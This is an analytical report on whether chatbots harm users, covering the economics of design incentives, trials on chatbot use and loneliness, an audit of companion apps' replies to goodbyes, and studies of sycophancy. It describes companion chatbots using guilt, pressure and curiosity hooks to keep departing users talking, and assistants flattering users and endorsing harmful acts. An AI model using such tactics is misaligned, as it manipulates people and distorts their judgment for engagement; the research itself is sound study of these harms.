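Customers often discipline companies by leaving. A restaurant that makes people ill overnight loses them quickly, because they know what they ate. But someone who becomes a little lonelier over a year of talking to a chatbot cannot know how the year would have gone without it. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers struggle to judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair or a vitamin pill.

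Even users who knew about the harm might not leave, since people tend to like a model that flatters them. A company that makes its chatbot more restrained risks losing those users to a competitor, giving up revenue without protecting them. Much of the burden also falls on people who never chose the product. When a user is in crisis, family members and health services provide care that the operator doesn't pay for.

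An invented example shows how these problems affect a decision. Suppose that a design change would add $20 million to a company's yearly profit and cause $50 million of harm, after subtracting whatever users gain from it. The company pays only for the share of the harm, s, that claimants trace to the design and win in court. Its profit from the change, in millions of dollars, is

20 − 50s

which stays above zero until s exceeds 40%. That is a high bar. If claimants could trace a third of the harm and won half of those claims, the company would pay for a sixth of it, about $8.3 million, and keep $11.7 million.

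Legislatures could increase the company's liability by making claims easier to prove or by multiplying the damages. If damages were tripled, as they can be in American antitrust cases, the company would owe $25 million and the change would lose money. However, liability can also discourage a company from studying its own product, because the evidence it gathers may help claimants trace the harm.

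Mandatory disclosure works partly by prompting users to leave. Suppose the company had to publish the effects of the change, and enough people left to halve the gain to $10 million. The company would then break even if it paid for 20% of the harm, which is still more than the sixth it pays for now. But if the published data also helped claimants trace half of the harm instead of a third, the company would pay for a quarter of it, or $12.5 million, and the change would lose money. In this example, neither effect would be enough alone. If users like the design too much to leave, disclosure has to work through the courts.

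Common rules matter most when companies compete for the same users. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million comes from users who switch from a rival, and only $5 million from new business. The rival faces the same choice.

| Company's yearly profit before damages (invented) | Rival does without the change | Rival makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Company does without the change | $0 | −$15 million |
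| Company makes the change | +$20 million | +$5 million |

Before damages, each company is $20 million better off making the change whatever its rival does, so each will make it as long as s is below 40%. But when both make it, each gains only $5 million and causes $50 million of harm. If s is above 10%, damages exceed that gain, and both companies would be better off if neither had made the change. Between 10% and 40%, they should therefore welcome a rule that binds them both, even though neither will stop alone. Below 10%, they have a financial reason to oppose the rule. Legislators also have to identify the harmful design correctly, because if they ban a useful one, everybody loses it.

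### What pulls the other way

Companies do have reasons to look after their users. One is reputation, which helps explain why OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update so quickly. But concern for reputation works best against faults that people can see in a screenshot. The version that replaced the update flattered users more subtly, and that flattery lasted until August.

Business customers may help more steadily. A firm that uses a model to check contracts loses money if the model agrees with the firm's mistakes, and it can test for this before it buys. Consumer chatbots often run on the same models as business products, so ordinary users benefit from corrections made for businesses. This protection is weaker for tone and emotional manner, which an operator can adjust separately for the public.

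Many employees also care about the people who use their products. After OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave an internal talk in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users, colleagues sought him out to say how much the work mattered, and some offered to help. But concerned staff do not always get their way, as the April launch showed.

One defence of advertising is that it funds access for people who cannot pay. Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*. When Anthropic ran commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl, Altman accused it of serving mainly "rich people". AIChief quotes him as saying that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people use Claude in the whole United States. If chatbots do most people some good, a business model that excludes the poor also reduces wellbeing.

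OpenAI also does not need dependent users to grow. After releasing the safer model, it estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It could lose all of them and still meet its target of adding 10 million or more users. But the group is so small that all of them could also get worse without visibly changing the company's main numbers.

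Much of the disagreement is about why users return. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. This is probably right for recipes and computer code, but it is less convincing for personal conversations, because people also return to habits they would like to break. Return rates can't distinguish such habits from useful visits. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. Two months later, its staff received a target for daily users.

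## Does regular use make people dependent or lonelier?

Experiments can show whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse off, which return rates can't. Researchers randomly assign people to use different versions of the chatbot or to go without it for a while, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. In the trials so far, the average adult's loneliness has changed very little. But warmer chatbots made people sadder to part with them, and people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

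### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

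The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. Some people typed to the ordinary text version. Others spoke to a "neutral" voice with a professional manner or to an "engaging" voice that was livelier and more responsive. Within each version, some people could talk about anything, while the rest received a daily prompt. The prompt was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

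On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays might have caused them.

The trial is better suited to comparing versions of the chatbot. Among people who spent similar amounts of time with it, those who used either of its voices ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. These advantages faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. People given personal prompts ended slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who conversed freely.

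The comparison of voice with text has a weakness, because it matches people by how long they used the chatbot, and the version of the chatbot affected that time. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text 4.4, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was an unusually keen text user, while six minutes was typical for the engaging voice. If keen users tend to be lonelier, this matching will make voice look better than it is. Dropout is another concern, since Phang and colleagues report that fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial.

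### Why heavy users are lonelier

In the result that attracted the most attention, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less socialising. But the participants, not the researchers, chose how much time they spent, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

Chatbot use may make people lonelier by replacing time with friends, but lonely people may also use chatbots more because they are lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but this doesn't account for changes in people's lives during the month. Suppose a woman's partner moves out in the second week, and she becomes lonelier and starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour each evening. The data would show a heavy user whose loneliness had risen, even if the conversations were helping her. To find out whether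 the time itself does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to spend longer with the chatbot than others.

Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to text or voice, text conversations were more emotional. People who choose voice probably differ from people who type, or use it for different purposes, so comparing the two groups in ordinary use can mislead about the effect of voice.

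The same study found that emotional use is spread unevenly. Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Even in this group, most people almost never showed any given sign of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The top tenth for each sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's use stayed steady or became less emotional, while a minority's became more emotional.

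In the trial, the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most became clearly less social and more dependent. More of them had been assigned the engaging voice with no set topic than any other condition. Because conditions were assigned at random, this is some evidence that a lively manner and open-ended conversation can cause heavy use, rather than only attracting people already inclined to it.

### An adjustable dose of warmth

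*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers wanted to vary only how hard a chatbot tries to form a bond with its user. They counted humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and shows of interest in the user as relationship-seeking behaviour.

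Their method works inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a further list of numbers, a steering vector, which pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking replies. While the chatbot was writing, they added a multiple of it, λ:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

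At λ = 0, the chatbot, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. It was warmer at positive values and colder and more formal at negative ones. The researchers used λ instead of written instructions to be friendly because users can override instructions by asking for something else, and wording is hard to adjust in even steps. In a preliminary test, 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ and that the replies still made sense.

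The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of five values of λ between −1 and +1. It also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

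How engaging people found the chatbot and how attached they became to it both rose with its warmth until λ reached about 0.5, then fell. At λ = 1 people liked the chatbot less, perhaps because so much emotion from a machine is off-putting. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's warmth to please its users would therefore tend to settle near the level that produces the most attachment.

Developers seem to have been making their models more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model, GPT-4.1, score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the trial's chatbot at λ = 0.28, a little over halfway from its default to the peak.

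### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. To measure wanting, they asked each week how sad people felt when conversations ended, which they call separation distress. They also asked whether people planned to seek AI companionship in the future.

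| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Average for warm chatbots (λ above 0) minus cold ones (λ below 0) |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful | No reliable difference |
| Makes the user feel understood | +10 |
| Separation distress | +6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +6 |

By the twentieth conversation, warm chatbots had lost 62% of their early advantage in engagement over cold ones. Slightly more than half of that loss came from rising engagement with the cold chatbots, which gained 0.19 points per conversation while the warm ones lost 0.17. Raters who judge a single conversation therefore see the warm chatbots' advantage at its largest.

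Separation distress rose over the month, and it rose faster with warm chatbots. Friends also grow more attached as the novelty wears off, so the rise isn't worrying in itself. But friends usually come to understand each other better, and participants felt less understood each week, especially by the warm chatbots. Much of the increase in distress also came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Six points of sadness at the end of a month-long routine is far less serious than being unable to stop.

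Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also personal. The study classified people by whether their scores rose or fell, regardless of how much, so the 23% may include people whose feelings hardly changed.

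To measure attachment through behavior rather than questionnaires, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. However, on average, people with warm chatbots were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

### Effects on health, and the role of memory

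Talking to a warmer chatbot for the month did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into scores for emotional health, which covers depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others. They express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group past about 4% of the others.

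The difference in emotional health between people using warm and cold chatbots was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks unlikely.

Warm chatbots lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so the gap may have arisen because discussing policy helped, not because discussing personal matters hurt. The comparison with people who had only one conversation is less reliable, however, because participants were not randomly assigned to the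 studies.

Memory made little difference. People noticed when the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for a version without memory. But they did not find it more engaging, likeable or helpful, and their health was no different. Memory made the chatbot seem more like a friend by 3 points, while a warm manner did so by 14. Warm chatbots also seemed more personalised, even when they had no memory.

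This weakens the case for limiting memory to prevent attachment, as some proposed rules would do. But a month of short conversations gives a chatbot much less to remember than years of daily use, and memory can still make replies more sycophantic.

### Taking AI away

Neither trial shows how participants would have fared without AI, because Fang's had no group that went without it and Kirk's made only a loose comparison between daily use and a single conversation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

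Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met others in person more often and felt better supported, without working shorter hours. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not measurably change. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

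Few of these people were looking for a companion, since 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical help from AI replaces small exchanges with other people. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues when they could not ask ChatGPT. But only 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to people in this way. People who had used ChatGPT for more minutes a day also did not benefit more from giving it up, although one would expect them to if it had been taking up their social time. The benefit was larger for people who had had an account for longer.

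The participants also knew that they were giving up AI, so they may have made an effort to see people or expected to feel better. All had agreed to stop for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone very attached to ChatGPT. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, whose members had much less money at stake. An analysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar results. The effect is also small. If giving up AI did nothing, a gap in loneliness as large as the one during the experiment would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

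### When a chatbot helps

In other experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. It helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, people felt this relief repeatedly over a week. The best explanation was that the chatbot made them feel heard.

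In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) describe this kind of relief as temporary. They also cite evidence that chatbots reduced anxiety and improved wellbeing in structured mental health programmes, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support. Those programmes have a therapeutic purpose that ordinary companion apps lack, so their results may not apply to those apps.

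Temporary relief is still worth something. A person awake at three in the morning with nobody to call is better off if an hour's conversation makes the night bearable, even if he is just as lonely the following month. The experiments on short-term relief and the month-long trials are compatible because repeated short-term relief doesn't necessarily make someone less lonely over time.

People can also feel cared for by a chatbot without becoming less lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used AI socially, and sorted them into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who felt an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more strongly that the relationship met their need for care and belonging, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. The survey was done at a single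 point in time, so it can't show what effect the bond had. Someone who thinks feeling cared for is good in itself might still count that as a benefit.

The advantage of companions over other pastimes may disappear over a longer period. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is some evidence against the view that companions are inherently addictive, although 183 people are too few to show what happens to a small minority.

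### Following people for a year

No trial has lasted a year, so the evidence on longer use comes from repeated surveys of the same people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and they now used it more for companionship and confided in it more.

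Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between how much people used Character.AI at the start of the study and their wellbeing a year later. They did find an indirect link through continued use. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who did had lower wellbeing. The researchers argue that chatbots were displacing human company.

That may be right, but the survey could not establish the order of events. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing at the same time, so the pattern would equally fit someone who turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away. The indirect links were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Of the original group, 63% did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who did return had started out less happy and had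 used chatbots less intensively, though Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure.

Members of the same group published another survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2026), in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It questioned 1,131 Character.AI users once. More intensive users reported higher wellbeing, but users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used the chatbots intensively or told them a lot. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship, and there was no sign that the chatbots made up for those missing relationships.

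Even in this survey, it was hard to tell why people used Character.AI. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51% described their relationship with its chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show that their loneliness worsened, although Stanford University announced the results under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The paper also acknowledges that unhappy people may be more likely to seek out AI companions.

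There is better evidence that loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship later, and people who did so tended to be lonelier afterwards. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other. But following people over time doesn't rule out other causes, such as a bereavement or a long illness, that could increase chatbot use first and loneliness later.

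Suh, Hadley and Saha looked for early signs of problematic AI use by comparing 114 adults' reasons for using AI in August 2024 with the problems they reported a year later. Every motive, including practical ones, predicted more problematic use. What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for frequency of use.

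Part of this result may come from how the questionnaire measures problematic use. One sign it counts is turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher partly by definition. Problematic use was also rare, with an average score of 1.62 out of 5 and only seven people above the midpoint.

The same people had taken part in an earlier experiment, in which researchers asked some of them to discuss social and emotional matters with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. This group became more attached to the chatbot but not measurably more dependent on it. A year later, the researchers found no reliable difference between this group and participants who had used AI as usual.

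### Drifting into emotional support

Much of this research assumes that people decide to seek comfort from AI, but Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people more often come across it while doing something else. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic reply. They argue that people who discover AI is good at this go back to it and turn to friends less. AI is always available, and people can confide in it without risking embarrassment or burdening anyone.

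Shi and colleagues drew their evidence from the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people given personal prompts, preference for humans fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who chose their own topics, the figures were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people given impersonal prompts.

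Because the trial assigned people to groups at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot make people more willing to have more of them. It is weaker evidence that people start having them without intending to, because the trial told one group to raise personal matters. The group given impersonal prompts, whose conversations most resembled practical use, barely changed its preferences. The group that could talk about anything comes closest to everyday use, and its shift gives the argument some support.

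People can also say they would rather talk to an AI about some subjects without abandoning their friends or being distressed when the AI is unavailable. In the same trial, personal prompts slightly reduced emotional dependence compared with free conversation.

### Why the findings conflict

Whether a chatbot seems to help depends partly on what researchers compare it with.

| Experiment | Comparison | Length | Effect on loneliness |
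|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion or another activity, such as watching videos | One session | Lower after using the companion |
| *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | Companion or word games | 21 days | No overall difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | Four weeks | No measurable difference in social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI or one day | Two weeks | Lower without AI |

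A chatbot's effect on loneliness depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Using one can be better than watching videos alone but worse than ringing a friend. A student who asks ChatGPT about her coursework may miss a conversation with her flatmate, while a housebound man with no visitors has little company to lose. The same product could make her lonelier and him less lonely, and an experiment with equal numbers of people like each of them might find no average effect.

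The studies also measure different kinds of loneliness. Asking people right after a conversation how lonely they feel measures a passing mood, which a chatbot can easily change without changing their answers to the longer questionnaires. A chatbot's design also affects mood, as the warm chatbots showed, so a study of only one chatbot can't show whether its result would hold for a colder one.

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If warm chatbots had worsened the emotional health of 4% of Kirk's participants by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would have moved by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the trial's margin of error. Around a billion people use chatbots, so 4% would be 40 million people. Rarer harms, such as psychosis, are even harder to detect, because a trial of 2,000 people would probably not include any cases of something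 that happens to one user in 10,000.

Another gap is that Fang, Kirk and Zhao all studied adults, as did the year-long surveys, while most of the new laws on companion chatbots are meant to protect children. A teenager who is still learning how to make friends could have more to lose than an adult who already has them, or more to gain from practising, and these studies don't show which.

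## Do chatbots flatter and manipulate their users?

A chatbot can influence people in ways they would object to, even if it doesn't make them lonelier. Some companion apps, for example, answer a goodbye with a line such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the term is defined by the speaker's intent, the effect on the listener or the way the influence works.

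### Can something without intentions manipulate?

If manipulation requires intent, the operator is the one to accuse. The line about "one more thing" is then manipulative if an engineer told the model to keep people talking when they try to leave, but not if the model picked it up from romantic fiction or from training that happened to reward long conversations. The user reads the same words and stays just as long in either case. This definition fits how we usually blame people, but it makes manipulation very hard for outsiders to identify, because the evidence is in the company's files.

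Manipulation can be defined solely by a message's effect, such as whether people stay after they had decided to leave. Researchers can measure that effect, but "your train has been cancelled" would also make people stay, and nobody would call that manipulative. Requiring that the message leave the person worse off would exclude the train example, but then a guilt trip that failed wouldn't count as manipulation either.

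It may be better to ask how the influence works, and whether it gives people a reason they can weigh. News of a cancelled train gives them one, but a chatbot's "I want to say one more thing" leaves out what that thing is, so the user stays out of curiosity. Anyone can judge this from the words alone, which makes it the most practical approach for testing products. Some cases are borderline, since thriller writers end chapters in much the same way and their readers appreciate it. Some philosophers also require that the influence be hidden, in which case a chatbot that openly begs would not count as manipulative.

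De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) combine these ideas in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They call a message emotionally manipulative if it invokes a specific emotion, follows a clear signal that the user is leaving, and attempts to override the user's decision to leave by exploiting emotional vulnerability. "Attempts" suggests intent, but the researchers had only the apps' replies, so they judged messages by their wording. They leave open whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps or training produced them.

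### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, depending on the set. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was more than half.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then classified the replies and agreed on nearly all of them.

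PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never did, so companion apps can evidently work without these tactics. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it gives 31%. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of those may be possessive by design. Users who chose a possessive character may not mind when it tries to keep them from leaving.

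Two experiments tested the tactics' effects. In one, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. It answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the other, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

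| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the goodbye | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral farewell) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
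| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. (The second experiment used a plainer neutral farewell, "Okay. That's all for now".)

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. The paper reports up to 14 times as much engagement, but that figure is for messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.6. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone replies to "Goodbye and take care". The most effective tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer.

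Curiosity explained much of the response to "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages that all five tactics produced. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one person whose companion said it feared being alone replied, "You take care of yourself too." Some of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave, which supports calling the tactics manipulative.

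However, the researchers told these participants to say goodbye when their paid session ended. Someone with their own reason to leave might ignore the same line. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. But 15 minutes is very different from a year of daily use, when guilt may matter more or the trick may stop working.

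The crudest tactics could drive customers away. Begging and restraint made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. Hinting at something more had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. If real customers behave the same way, a company that tracks cancellations will drop begging and restraint but keep the hints, which hold people longest. But people who read a single exchange from an invented app may not accurately predict what they would do with an app they use.

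De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics match descriptions of manipulative design in American and European law. Their audit covered only companion apps, so it doesn't show how assistants such as ChatGPT respond when users say goodbye.

### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether assistants flatter users, using 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. The human answers endorsed what the person asking had done or planned in 39% of cases. The paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models, which seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%.

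The Decoder reproduces an example from the study in which someone asks whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular answer on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a conflict. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51%, about the rate expected from random guessing. Because the test included no blameless posters, it can't show whether the models favour whoever is asking or can't tell who is at fault.

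In the third test, the researchers gave the models 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They set aside replies that were neutral or only implied approval, which left 1,432 statements for the typical model. The models endorsed 47% of the statements that remained, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint, reports that models still endorsed people's actions far more often than humans did when replies were counted in other ways.

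Measures of flattery can also penalise good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to begin by showing that the writer had listened. A standard set of indicators then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. Cheng's measure avoids much of this problem because it counts approval of people's actions but not sympathy for their feelings.

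### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see whether such replies affect people's judgment. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit's readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either backed or criticised them as the poster. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

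On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people who talked to the critical one. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

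People in the live experiment nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use it again. Participants often described flattering chatbots as objective or honest. A company that relied on ratings and return visits would have chosen the flattering chatbot, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

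People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply changed their judgment of the dispute just as much. Whether its tone was warm or neutral also made no difference to their judgment. Labeling AI replies or making them sound more mechanical is therefore unlikely to protect users from bad advice.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Also, no independent person judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. A chatbot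 could wrongly convince someone that standing up to a bullying relative was unjustified, and the experiment would count his new willingness to apologise as an improvement.

Two members of the same team later helped to run experiments that did include a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a flattering or a neutral model. After one conversation, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at seeing that person's side. This suggests that the critical chatbot accounted for part of the earlier effect, though it isn't a failed replication, because the questions differed from Cheng's.

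In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, the flattered group was less satisfied with its real social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though it spent as much time with other people. It was also nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends or family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard people apply to their friends. Consistent with this, the flattered group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, while the neutral group reported a wider gap.

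Many people prefer a flattering chatbot, but not everyone does. In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of users might therefore accept a less agreeable chatbot if companies offered one.

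### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Cheng's team tested its 11 models between March and August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced theirs several times. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) checked whether 50 widely cited results about language models still hold, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For six of the eleven results on sycophancy and deception, a fifth or less of the original effect remained. For example, models have mostly stopped abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. But their tendency to give praise that follows the user's own preference has become stronger.

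Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, also found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation. But progress has not been steady or universal. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which is statistically no better than Gemini 2.0. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that every open model tested after feedback training sometimes dropped its answer when the user objected. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

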